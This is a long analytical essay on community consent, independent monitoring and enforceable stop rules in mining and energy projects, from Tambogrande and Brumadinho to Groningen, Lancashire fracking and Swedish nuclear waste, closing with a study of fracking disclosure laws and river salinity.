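Tambogrande is a town in an irrigated valley in northern Peru, known for its mangoes and limes. Part of a gold and copper deposit lay beneath it, and Manhattan Minerals, a small Canadian company, proposed an open pit that would have displaced about half the residents. The company could hardly conceal the displacement, and it promised new houses and jobs and argued that mining and farming could coexist.

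Residents did not have to accept the company's account of the risks, because Robert Moran, an American hydrologist working with Oxfam America and other groups, reviewed its early environmental studies and found serious gaps. The dispute also became violent in February 2001, when protesters burned company property. The next month a gunman killed Godofredo García Baca, a farmer who had helped lead the opposition.

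The municipality held a referendum on 2 June 2002, and about 94% of voters rejected mining. Peru's government said the result had no legal force, and Manhattan kept its option on the deposit for another eighteen months. The option ended in December 2003, when the state mining company found that Manhattan had not met the financial conditions. Manhattan wrote off $59.3 million.

The voters did not legally stop the mine, but they may have stopped it in practice by making investors reluctant to back a small company whose host town had refused it almost unanimously. Manhattan might have failed to raise the money anyway. Other towns copied the method. In March 2003 voters in Esquel, Argentina, rejected a gold mine by about four to one, and in 2006 its developers wrote down $379 million in assets.

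A vote in eastern India did have legal force. A subsidiary of the mining company Vedanta had built a $1 billion refinery at Lanjigarh to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium, from nearby hills. After long protests over Indigenous rights, land and the environment, the Indian government revoked the mine's environmental permits in 2010, and Vedanta's shares fell by around 10%. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that mining could go ahead only if the local village councils agreed, and all twelve refused.

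Franks and colleagues note that the refinery then had to bring in ore from elsewhere and shut down at times, and that Vedanta abandoned a planned $1.5 billion expansion. The court had made the villagers' consent a formal requirement, so their leverage did not depend on the company's finances, whereas local leverage in Tambogrande may have. Vedanta's billion-dollar investment did not change the result, although most of that money was in the refinery, which could run on other ore.

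### A watchdog that the company pays for

Ekati, Canada's first diamond mine, is about 300 kilometres north-east of Yellowknife in the Northwest Territories. Its diamonds lay in volcanic rock beneath lakes, so the developer, BHP, had to say openly that it would drain some of the lakes. Dene, Métis and Inuit people hunted caribou in the area. In August 1996 the Canadian government gave the project conditional approval. BHP had 60 days to make satisfactory progress on an environmental agreement and on separate agreements to share benefits with Indigenous groups. BHP therefore needed the groups' cooperation during those two months, although they did not gain a formal veto.

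BHP signed the environmental agreement with the federal and territorial governments in January 1997, and the mine opened the following year. The agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. Indigenous groups appoint four of its seven directors, and the company and the two governments jointly choose the other three after consulting those groups.

The company pays most of the agency's costs. This compromises the agency less than it would an auditor the company could replace, because an agreement with two governments requires the company to pay, and the company cannot remove the directors that Indigenous groups appoint. The agency also publishes its own reports, so it comes close to independent verification, though the company can still dispute the size of the budget. The arrangement also depends on the company staying solvent, and a later owner of Ekati sought protection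 from its creditors in April 2020.

The agency reviews monitoring data and management plans, takes part in licensing hearings and makes recommendations. The company and the governments must either follow a recommendation or explain in writing why they will not. The agency cannot compel the company to act; that power belongs to the boards that set licence conditions and to the governments, which can enforce the agreement and hold a financial security for cleaning up the site.

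Ekati operated for decades under several owners without the kind of confrontation that stopped Conga. The agency was not the only reason, because the mine also brought jobs, contracts and payments under the benefit agreements. Lasting consent also doesn't prove that the mine did little harm. The Bathurst caribou herd, which ranges across the area, fell from several hundred thousand animals in the 1990s to fewer than 10,000. Hunters and biologists have named mines and roads among the possible causes, along with hunting and a changing climate. Through the agency, local people had a source of information they had reason to trust and a company that was obliged to answer them.

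### Certified stable

The Brazilian mining company Vale had strong reason to take tailings dams seriously after November 2015, when a dam at the Samarco mine, which it owned jointly with BHP, collapsed and buried homes along the Doce River. Kemp, Worden and Owen (2016) point out in *Differentiated social risk* that the dam had stood since 1977 and that nobody had considered it a significant risk to local people until the day it failed.

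On 25 January 2019 another dam collapsed in the same state, at Vale's iron ore mine in Brumadinho, killing 270 people. Many were Vale's workers and contractors, some of them at lunch in a canteen the company had put directly below the dam.

Brazilian rules required mine owners to file regular declarations that their dams were stable, and an outside firm had to certify them. Vale, which owned the Brumadinho dam, chose and paid its certifier, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD. The company's engineers certified the dam twice in 2018, after calculating a safety factor of 1.09 for the most worrying kind of failure, in which waterlogged tailings suddenly behave like a liquid. The factor compares a dam's strength with the load on it, and at 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

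In an email that May, one of the engineers had predicted that Vale would press them on whether they would sign even if the dam fell short. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy refused to certify the dam. Vale's own specialists also had doubts. Reuters reported in February 2019 that an internal document from October 2018 had listed the dam among those needing attention, with twice the maximum probability of failure allowed by the company's guidelines.

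Vale had a specific finding about the danger and did not make it public. The people in the canteen could not see the calculations, and the certificate gave them and the authorities a reason not to ask. Such formal assurance can be worse than none, because villagers who know nobody has checked a dam may be suspicious of it.

After the deaths, Brazil banned upstream dams, a cheap design in which each new level rests partly on the tailings beneath it. Vale's chief executive stepped down, and in 2021 the company settled with the authorities for 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time. Large investors led by the Church of England Pensions Board asked hundreds of mining companies to disclose the location and condition of their dams.

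The courts have moved more slowly. Prosecutors charged sixteen people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in January 2020. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported in June that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal case. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reported on 1 December that the engineers who certified the dam would give evidence in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters.

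### Legal permission at Juukan Gorge

At Brumadinho the danger was hidden from the people it threatened. The traditional owners of Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP), knew the site far better than the mining company Rio Tinto did, but had no legal means of protecting it. On 24 May 2020 Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters there to expand an iron ore mine. The site was sacred to the PKKP, and people had used one of the shelters for some 46,000 years.

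Rio Tinto had a permit to destroy the site, which a state minister had approved in 2013 under a 1972 heritage law. The following year, archaeologists recovered thousands of objects there, including part of a belt of plaited human hair about 4,000 years old. Genetic tests linked the hair to ancestors of the PKKP, the site's traditional owners. The law gave them no right to appeal against the permit and did not require the minister to reconsider it after such a discovery.

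The PKKP also had a contract with Rio Tinto that paid them for mining on their land but limited their freedom to object. Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the pit, three of which would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth to reach about eight million tonnes of ore, worth some A$135 million, and did not tell the PKKP about the alternatives. An Australian parliamentary inquiry revealed these facts after the explosion, though they would have been more useful in 2013, when the company was still seeking permission.

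Because the destruction was lawful, the first consequences came from public and investor pressure. Rio Tinto's board initially cut the bonuses of the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, and two other senior managers. Australian pension funds and other shareholders thought this far too lenient, and in September 2020 the company announced that all three would leave. Investors had leverage that the PKKP lacked, but they used it only after the damage had become an international scandal.

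Changing the law proved harder. Western Australia brought a new heritage act into force in July 2023, then announced its repeal about five weeks later after farmers and other landowners objected. The state returned to the 1972 law with amendments, including a right for traditional owners to seek a review of ministers' decisions. Rio Tinto went further than the amended law in 2025, when it signed a deal giving the PKKP a say in mine planning from the start. The deal came too late for the shelters, but it addresses the fault in the earlier arrangement, under which the company asked about heritage after deciding what to mine.

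### Cobre Panamá and the protection of sunk capital

The closure of Cobre Panamá suggests that money already spent on a mine does not protect it. The open-pit copper mine, run by a subsidiary of Canada's First Quantum Minerals, stands in a forested area near Panama's Atlantic coast. Panamanian lawyer Roy Durling (2025) writes in the legal guide *Mining 2025* that copper made up 80% of the country's exports between 2019 and 2023. The company directly employed about 7,000 people, and the mine contributed around 3% of gross domestic product.

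The company also had an unusually strong contract. Panama's legislature had turned the company's 1996 concession into a law, a form designed to reassure investors in large projects that the terms would not change. The Centro de Incidencia Ambiental (CIAM), an environmental law group, challenged that law in 2009. In *Environmental Victory in Panama*, CIAM complained that the case took about nine years. The Supreme Court did not rule the law unconstitutional until late 2017. The government had awarded the concession without public bidding, and the judges held that it had ignored the environmental risks.

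The mine went ahead despite the ruling, which became fully binding only in late 2021. Until then the government honoured the contract. The company invested more than $6 billion before mining began, and it started exporting copper in 2019, two years after the court had rejected the mine's legal basis. At this stage sunk capital had much the effect that Franks and colleagues would expect. When the old contract lapsed, the government's first concern was to keep the mine running on better terms.

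Panama's legislature approved a new contract for a Canadian copper mine on 20 October 2023. The contract raised royalties from 2–4% under the old law to 12–16% of gross earnings, and the company promised at least $375 million a year in royalties and taxes. Martínez and Zamorano (2023), in *Panama’s Supreme Court declares 20-year contract for Canadian copper mine unconstitutional*, report that a broad coalition of Panamanians, worried above all about water, then blocked stretches of the Pan-American Highway. Others took small boats to the mine's port and kept supplies out, and a ship carrying coal turned back after protesters threw rocks at it.

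The legislature tried to calm the protests by banning new metal mining concessions, but rejected a proposed referendum on the contract. On 27 November the Supreme Court unanimously struck the contract down. Durling explains that the judges found it breached at least 25 articles of the constitution. As before, the government had skipped public bidding and the contract lacked environmental safeguards. Mining stopped, and the company cut its workforce to 1,000.

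The protests and the courts both helped stop the mine. CIAM had won in court in 2017, but the mine stayed open. The blockades of 2023 cut off its supplies and made the contract a national emergency. Blockades eventually end, but the court's later ruling removed the mine's right to operate, despite the very large investment in it.

It did give First Quantum a strong position afterwards. The company reportedly claimed $30 billion from Panama in international arbitration, and other investors and suppliers claimed or threatened to claim billions more. In 2025 First Quantum dropped one case and suspended another to make talks possible. Newsroom Panama's *Sources Say that the Panama Government will Recommend a Copper Mine Restart* (2026) reports that a government study published in September 2026 found the closure had cost more than 30,000 jobs and nearly $1.4 billion in taxes and royalties. The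 closure also hurt First Quantum, which once got 40% of its revenue from the mine.

Abandoning an idle mine is also dangerous. President José Raúl Mulino, who took office in July 2024, suggested restarting the mine temporarily to pay for a proper closure, and a government commission recommended much the same at the end of September 2026. *Cobre Panamá volvería a producir* (Hernández, 2026) reports that the company would have to finance the closure, shrink the area it occupies and accept a final date with no extensions. But the commission did not propose a date, and Mulino acknowledged that the process might take decades. Environmentalists fear that ordinary mining will continue under the name "orderly closure".

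The government can cite a June 2026 audit in which the inspection company SGS gave the mine a compliance score of 88%. Unlike Vale's auditor, SGS was working for the state. But a good score answers only some of the objections, because an auditor can check whether a mine meets its obligations, but not whether Panamanians want it or whether the state awarded the contract lawfully.

Mulino announced formal negotiations on 16 November 2026. Newsroom Panama's *The Cobre Panamá Mine* (2026) reported that First Quantum's shares rose 8.2% in early trading the next day. Unions, environmentalists and community groups marched against reopening the mine that day. Negotiators first met on 23 November, and the company accepted five principles, including state ownership of the minerals and compliance with the constitution. According to Balboa News' *Cobre Panamá* (2026), the principles did not settle the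 legal basis for mining, Panama's share of the proceeds or the enforcement of environmental duties. The government has promised a public consultation but has not explained how objections could change the terms.

As of late November the mine was still shut. If it reopens, the protesters will have won three years without mining and probably a stricter agreement, but not the permanent end to mining that many of them wanted. The money already invested in the mine did not prevent its closure but has made it hard to keep shut.

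### Whose tool is social licence?

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, see social licence as the mining industry's way of defending itself against opposition and staying viable, although companies talk about it as something they owe to communities. They trace its appeal to *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report that portrayed a distrusted industry under threat from its opponents. They grant that social licence made companies pay more attention to social issues. But it offered no shared plan for development and no way to win back the confidence of people whom mining had harmed, because companies still thought mainly about risks to themselves.

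Much in these cases supports them. Rio Tinto presumably counted its agreement with the PKKP as a sign of good relations, but the agreement discouraged the PKKP from objecting. In the budget with a 50% margin for conflict, neighbours are a source of delay to plan for.

Communities have also turned the idea of social licence against the industry. By insisting that a permit was not enough, residents of Tambogrande and Cajamarca defeated projects that had official backing, and Panamanians closed a mine that their legislature had just approved. Social licence was more than a public relations exercise, since companies wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars when they failed to get it. But the phrase itself probably contributed little to these victories. The opponents could block roads, hold votes and petition courts. At Juukan Gorge, where people had none of these options, talk of good relations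 did not save the site. The idea may have mattered more inside the companies. Several people whom Franks and colleagues interviewed thought that community relations staff needed to learn the "language of costs" to be heard by their own managers.

That language leaves out some of the people at risk. Kemp and colleagues argue that the mining industry confuses risk to people with risk to projects, and tends to notice risk to people only when it rebounds on the company as outrage or opposition. Anyone assessing Brumadinho this way would have looked for angry neighbours and blocked roads, and missed the workers in the canteen, who weren't protesting because they had no idea the dam was about to fail.

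## Energy cases: what followed when the danger was admitted

Vale did not disclose its doubts about the Brumadinho dam, but energy companies and officials have often acknowledged a danger years before anyone acted on it. The five cases below differ mainly in who could halt the work and what they stood to lose by halting it.

### BP: a pledge the company could cancel

In May 1997 John Browne, chief executive of British Petroleum (BP), told an audience at Stanford University that leading scientists now largely agreed that people were influencing the climate. The oil industry had long maintained that nobody had proved this. In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) conceded that much remained uncertain but argued that companies should act once society took the possibility seriously rather than wait for conclusive proof.

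In the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*, an anonymous industry figure said, "He's out of the church." Browne (2013) recalled in *A fractured future* that the American Petroleum Institute, the main US trade body for oil companies, had used almost the same phrase, and that some campaigners had accused BP of greenwash.

Browne estimated that BP's own operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the fuel its customers burned brought the total to about 95 million tonnes, or 1% of all human emissions. In 1998 he set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from the operations alone to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. A tenth of 9 million tonnes is 0.9 million, which is less than 1% of the 95 million total.

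To meet the target, BP gave its business units emissions allowances that they could trade with one another. David Victor and Joshua House interviewed managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system* (2006) and found that no money changed hands. They thought the scheme mainly made managers aware of cuts that would save money anyway. BP reached its target eight years early, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*, and later estimated that it had gained about $650 million. Environmental Defense had worked with BP on emissions trading and counted the company as a partner, so its praise was not independent.

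The cuts were real, but Browne had promised nothing that would shrink the business. He expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million within ten years, and thought efficient companies would find this very profitable. He described alternative energy as an addition, "not instead of oil and gas". BP hoped to reach $1 billion in solar sales within a decade, but it closed its solar business in 2011.

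In August 2020, when the pandemic had made oil cheap, a later chief executive, Bernard Looney, did pledge to cut BP's oil and gas production. By 2030 it would be 40% below its 2019 level, which was equivalent to about 2.6 million barrels of oil a day. The pledge excluded BP's large share of output from the Russian company Rosneft. In February 2023, after prices had recovered and BP had just announced a record profit, Looney reduced the planned cut to 25%. BP also lowered its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 35–40% to 20–30% (Fortune, 2025).

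Two years later Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, dropped the production cut altogether. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) set a new goal of 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. That is only 4–12% below the 2019 level, and at least 700,000 barrels a day more than the original pledge allowed. According to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025), BP also cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned spending on renewable energy. Pressure on the company to change course had grown after news that the activist investor Elliott had built a 5% stake.

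Nobody outside the company could hold BP to its pledge. Shareholders had endorsed the climate plan in 2022 with 88% of the vote, but BP did not put the reversal to a vote. At the annual meeting in April 2025, about a quarter of votes opposed re-electing the chair, Helge Lund, who had already announced that he would leave. People exposed to floods and heatwaves had no land, permits or labour to withhold from BP. The main leverage was capital, and the investors who used it most effectively wanted BP to produce more oil.

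### Groningen: thirty years from admission to closure

The Groningen gas field in the northern Netherlands began producing in 1963. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, ran the field, which earned the Dutch state about €363 billion over sixty years. Extraction caused almost 1,600 earthquakes. *Groningers before Gas*, published in 2023 by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, explains how extraction continued for so long.

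After an earthquake near the city of Assen in 1986, the geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction. A NAM spokesperson dismissed this as a fairy tale. NAM accepted the connection in 1993, when a research committee that included NAM, the national weather institute and the mining regulator confirmed it. The researchers expected no earthquake above magnitude 3.3 and only slight damage. NAM was legally liable for that damage, but claims were few in those years and it could easily afford to pay them. The admission therefore settled who would pay for the damage, but it did not lead anyone to reconsider how much gas to extract.

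The weather institute later raised its estimate of the maximum magnitude to 3.8 and then, in 2004, to 3.9. Its 2004 study left a 16% chance of a stronger earthquake, but NAM, its owners and the researchers themselves treated 3.9 as an absolute limit. Magnitude was also a poor guide to damage, because Groningen's earthquakes were shallow and its soil was soft. In August 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake at the village of Huizinge produced the same peak ground acceleration as a magnitude 5.8 earthquake had at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992.

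Two employees of the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, then analysed the Groningen earthquakes separately and found too little data to support any upper limit. In January 2013 the agency advised the government to cut production as fast as realistically possible. Former heads of the agency told the inquiry that extraction would have stopped at once at a smaller field, but the country depended too heavily on Groningen.

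The decision was up to Henk Kamp, the minister of economic affairs, whose ministry set energy policy and also had officials in the partnership that extracted and sold the gas. Kamp ordered more research but did not restrict production. Ministry officials had learned in November 2012 that adapted gas from other fields could replace about 20 billion cubic metres of Groningen gas a year, but did not tell him.

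Output then rose. In May 2013 GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, saw that the year's total would be unexpectedly high. It told the ministry that it could still limit the volume, and officials replied in June that it could go ahead. The field produced 54 billion cubic metres that year. The committee of inquiry calls this a record, but Natural Gas World's *Goodbye Groningen* puts the peak at more than 80 billion a year in the mid-1970s. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, rated the company's 2013 sales performance ten out of ten. For 2014, Kamp proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted more for the sake of the budget, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion.

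Residents and local authorities got further in court. In 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit than Kamp had. In 2017 it overturned the minister's approval of five years of extraction, which he had given without assessing the risks to residents. A criminal complaint had even more effect. That year a court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable, and Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted their joint venture to be responsible for the consequences of extraction. Both companies were already considering closure when another strong earthquake struck in January 2018 and the cabinet decided to end production by 2030. Closing the field would also cost the state less than before, because its gas revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017.

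Normal production at the Groningen gas field stopped in October 2023. In April 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law to close the field permanently, as Reuters' *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field* reported. About 450 billion cubic metres of gas remain underground. The state had granted NAM extraction rights in perpetuity, but the committee concluded that the company had lost its "moral licence to operate" in the region.

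Outsiders held NAM and the ministry to account by forcing a change that neither had wanted. NAM's admission contributed little to that change, and later expressions of regret did little for people with damaged homes. NAM apologised in 2015, Shell in 2016 and the prime minister in 2019. After the inquiry, the head of Shell's Dutch business conceded that the companies had not listened properly to residents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ministers, Shell admit failings over Groningen gas fields* (2023). Almost 12,000 buildings still needed reinforcing at that point. The government then offered €22 billion over thirty years for repairs, and New Energy Coalition's *Senate approves Groningen Act* describes the law that later gave the package a legal basis. Meanwhile, Shell and ExxonMobil sued the Netherlands for compensation, as oEnergetice.cz's *Production at the EU's largest gas field ends for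 good* reported.

### British fracking: a limit the company could not change

After leaving BP, Browne became chairman of Cuadrilla (Petersen, 2014). The company tried to produce gas from shale in Lancashire, in north-west England, by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which releases gas by pumping fluid into rock at high enough pressure to crack it.

In 2011 Cuadrilla's fracking set off two tremors near Blackpool, the larger of magnitude 2.3. Experts working for the company accepted that fracking had very probably caused them, and proposed that future operations stop if a tremor reached magnitude 1.7. Reviewers working for the government preferred 0.5. Ministers adopted the lower figure when they allowed fracking to resume at the end of 2012.

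Under the resulting "traffic light" system, a company could pump normally while tremors stayed below magnitude 0 and with caution between 0 and 0.5, but had to stop at 0.5 or above. After a magnitude 0.9 tremor near Cuadrilla's Preston New Road site on 14 December 2018, for example, the company suspended pumping for at least 18 hours and lowered the pressure in the well, while the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, compared the tremor with the fracking plan it had approved. The British Geological Survey published its own measurements, so residents did not have to rely on Cuadrilla's.

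Stoppages like this happened repeatedly. In February 2019 Cuadrilla's chief executive, Francis Egan, called for an urgent review of the limit, arguing that it had prevented the company from fracking most of its well as planned and was far stricter than limits abroad. The chemicals group Ineos, which held large shale licences, also wanted a higher limit. Natascha Engel, the government's commissioner for shale gas, resigned that April in protest at ministers' refusal to raise it. Ministers did not have to act to keep the limit, because it was already in force.

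Cuadrilla began fracking a second well on 15 August 2019. Six days later, a magnitude 1.55 tremor followed the day's pumping, and the company paused fracking (Twidale, 2019, *Britain's Cuadrilla pauses gas fracking after earth tremor*). It fracked for the last time on 23 August. On the morning of 26 August, a magnitude 2.9 tremor shook the area and reportedly damaged homes. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so this tremor moved the ground about 250 times as much as one at the limit of 0.5 and released some 4,000 times as much energy.

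Cuadrilla had apparently kept to its permitted limits. DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site that covers onshore drilling, obtained logs showing that the company had fracked only seven times that month, using much less fluid and sand than its plan allowed. DrillOrDrop's tremor tracker (2019) lists 134 tremors but no "red" events, because only tremors during pumping could count as red. Larger tremors after pumping did lead to pauses, but Cuadrilla could start again after each one, and a pause cannot prevent the next tremor if the rock is still moving days later. A rule that ended the whole operation at magnitude 1.55 would have prevented the pumping on 23 August, but might not have prevented the tremor.

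The Oil and Gas Authority suspended fracking at the site on the same day. In November the government stopped it throughout England after the regulator concluded that nobody could yet predict such tremors, according to JPT's *Britain Imposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2019). The moratorium applied to Cuadrilla, which had asked for a looser limit.

Ministers could lift the moratorium, and in September 2022 Liz Truss's government decided to lift it to increase energy production (Keating, *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*). Rishi Sunak restored it within weeks of replacing her. The moratorium was still in force in 2026, and on 4 November that year the government introduced a bill to make the ban on shale gas fracking permanent. *Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026) reported that the bill would also ban new oil and gas production licences.

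The ban covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 cubic metres in total, so smaller operations fall outside it. *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reports that operators were seeking to frack with smaller volumes at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. In a parliamentary debate in September, Alison Hume, a Labour MP whose constituency includes one of the sites, argued that there was strong evidence of the same risks as in large-scale fracking. Martin McCluskey, the junior energy minister, later said there was no clear evidence of such work causing tremors that people could feel. McCluskey could point to differences in rock and technique, but Cuadrilla's largest tremor followed only seven fracks with modest volumes of fluid, so volume alone is an uncertain measure of safety.

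Residents had little formal power over this. Lancashire's county council rejected Cuadrilla's application for the Preston New Road site in 2015, and a minister in London overruled it the next year.

### Swedish nuclear waste: proof before permission

Spent reactor fuel remains dangerous for around 100,000 years, and by the 1970s Swedish power companies were building new reactors without a settled plan for disposing of it. In 1977 parliament passed the Stipulation Act, which barred the companies from fuelling a new reactor until they had shown how and where they could dispose of the waste with complete safety. The act reversed the usual burden of proof, under which opponents would have had to show that the waste would cause harm.

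The companies responded with a joint research programme. Its engineers proposed to seal waste in corrosion-resistant canisters, surround these with clay and bury them about 500 metres down in ancient rock. The industry eventually adopted a version with copper canisters that hold the spent fuel itself. In 1978 the government wanted more evidence about the rock, and the dispute over nuclear power broke up the ruling coalition. The next government accepted the companies' case in 1979 after further drilling.

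In practice, a convincing plan was enough to count as "complete safety". The new reactors started up in the early 1980s, about forty years before anyone had permission to build the repository. The act did force the industry to pay for serious research early, but a strict reader could say that Sweden let the companies create the waste on the basis of a promise.

Finding a site was harder. In 1980, residents set up a guard post against planned test drilling at Kynnefjäll, a hill in western Sweden, and staffed it for almost twenty years. In the 1990s the industry's waste company, SKB, began looking for municipalities willing to be studied. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums, and SKB withdrew from both.

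The final choice was between Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both already had nuclear power stations. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 because the rock there was drier and less fractured. It also agreed on development projects worth up to 2 billion kronor for the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. This unusual split gave each municipality less reason to accept the repository for the money.

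Swedish law gave the host municipality a veto. The government could override it only in exceptional circumstances, such as having no other suitable site, and never tried to. Östhammar could also check what SKB told it, because a fund that nuclear companies paid into covered the cost of the municipality's own investigations and, for years, those of environmental groups. The radiation safety authority supported the project, but in January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve it until SKB had answered doubts about how quickly copper would corrode. SKB submitted further evidence the following year.

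Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour of the repository in October 2020. The government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025. SKB expected to bury the first canisters in the late 2030s.

This is the clearest case of formal consent among the five, but there are reasons not to read too much into the vote. SKB had spent years looking for receptive communities, and many people in Östhammar depended on the nuclear industry for work. The veto also expired once the government gave its approval, so a later council can object but cannot withdraw consent, whereas a mine's neighbours can withdraw a social licence.

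### US offshore drilling: revenue and safety in one agency

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had the power to stop dangerous offshore drilling and a financial reason to encourage it. James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the agency in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and policed safety on their rigs.

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was completing in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The national commission President Obama appointed to investigate published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. The commission found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had a built-in incentive to promote drilling from the start, and that revenue had become its dominant objective.

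BP had already acknowledged in its response plan for the Gulf that a spill could reach 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the flow in 2010. Errors elsewhere in the plan suggest that nobody read it closely. It listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP submitted it. Other large oil companies had filed almost identical plans. MMS, the only body in a position to question BP's plan, approved it anyway, so admitting the danger had no consequences for BP.

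MMS also took many of its technical safety requirements from standards written by the API, which lobbied for oil companies. The commission concluded that these standards were often ones almost every company could easily meet, and that their shortcomings had undermined the whole federal regulatory system. For example, neither the API nor MMS had explained how to perform a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon misread the results of that test a few hours before the explosion.

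The history of one rule is better evidence of regulatory capture. In 1991 MMS proposed requiring every offshore operator to adopt a programme for managing safety and environmental risks. The industry asked to develop its own version first. The API wrote one, and MMS left it voluntary for almost two decades. In 2009 the agency proposed a compulsory rule covering only part of the programme, and companies objected to that as well. The full programme became compulsory in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

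The industry got what it asked for, which left the public without a safeguard that the regulator considered necessary. The commission attributed this partly to lobbying and partly to Congress and successive presidents, who had welcomed the revenue while leaving MMS short of money and expertise. The history does not prove, however, that the missing rule would have saved the rig.

European experience suggests that separating safety regulation from the promotion of production could save lives. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain took offshore safety away from the department that promoted production. Between 2004 and 2009, according to the commission, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. After the 2010 disaster, the US government suspended deepwater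 drilling for about five months and divided the work of MMS among three bodies. The disaster cost BP more than $65 billion.

### Who held the stop rule

A stop rule is only as dependable as the party that can enforce or change it, so the table compares the five cases by who has that power.

| Case | Who could order a halt | What a halt would cost that party | Limit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
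| BP's oil and gas output | BP's board | Profits | None, only a target |
| Groningen | The economic affairs minister | Billions of euros in state revenue | No limit tied to earthquakes |
| Fracking in Lancashire | The regulator and ministers | Very little | A tremor of magnitude 0.5 |
| Swedish nuclear waste | The government and the host municipality | Electricity, jobs and local investment | Proof of safe disposal before fuelling |
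| US offshore drilling | The Minerals Management Service | Royalties and lease payments | None for the test that failed |

Moving the decision from the company to a public body was not enough to stop dangerous work. The Dutch ministry and the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) both let it continue while the state was earning billions from it. In Groningen, change came when courts with no share in the gas revenue could overrule the minister. AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to BP's arrangement, because the company that sets the threshold can also rewrite it.

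Fixing a limit in advance also shifted the burden of persuasion from the regulator to the company. The Dutch regulator had to persuade a reluctant minister to cut production, and in 2013 it failed. In Lancashire the limit already existed, so Cuadrilla had to persuade ministers to relax it, and the company also failed. Sweden went further by requiring the companies to prove their case before they could start.

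The British tremor limit might not have survived if keeping it had put a large part of the national budget at risk. Supporters of fracking put the industry's total investment in onshore shale gas at a little over £200 million, as Hayhurst reported, and the wells had yet to produce gas commercially. The Dutch state received about 65 times that much from natural gas in 2013 alone.

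## Measured effects of required disclosure and green advertising

Britain limited the tremors that fracking could cause, whereas many American states required companies to publish where they were fracking and which chemicals they pumped underground. Companies had been free to keep their chemicals secret because a 2005 federal law had exempted most fracking from the injection rules that protect drinking water. Many observers doubted that disclosure alone would make companies drill more carefully.

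The history of a single mine or gas field can't settle such doubts, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the information had stayed private. Researchers have come closer to an answer by comparing many sites or companies. Some have studied information that the law required companies to publish, and others have studied how companies chose to present themselves.

### Fracking laws and river water

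Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, combined records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states with 325,351 surface water readings from 2006 to 2019. The readings came from 2,209 watersheds, areas whose surface water drains to a common point. The researchers looked for four substances found in salty water: chloride, bromide, barium and strontium. Wastewater from fracked wells is high in all four, and they do not biodegrade, so high levels can indicate a leak or spill.

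Salt levels also depend on farming, the weather and the treatment of icy roads. To separate these influences from the effect of the laws, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, chloride falls from 50 to 43 milligrams per litre in a watershed with fracking after the state passes its law, and from 40 to 38 over the same period in a neighbouring watershed without fracking. The neighbour's fall of 2 milligrams per litre is used to estimate what would have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 5 milligrams per litre.

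The method assumes that the two watersheds would have followed parallel paths without the law. Nobody can prove that, but Bonetti and colleagues found no sign that the paths were diverging before the law took effect. The states also acted at different times, from Wyoming in August 2010 to Kentucky in March 2015, so a single national event or new drilling technique would be unlikely to produce an improvement that followed each state's date.

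After the laws took effect, salt concentrations in fracking areas fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the same state, and by 9% relative to the nearest watersheds. Some of those nearby watersheds lay downstream of fracking and probably became cleaner too, which would hide part of the effect. Limiting the comparison to watersheds on higher ground raised the estimate to around 17%. The evidence was strongest for chloride and barium. Bromide, which had the fewest readings, showed no reliable change.

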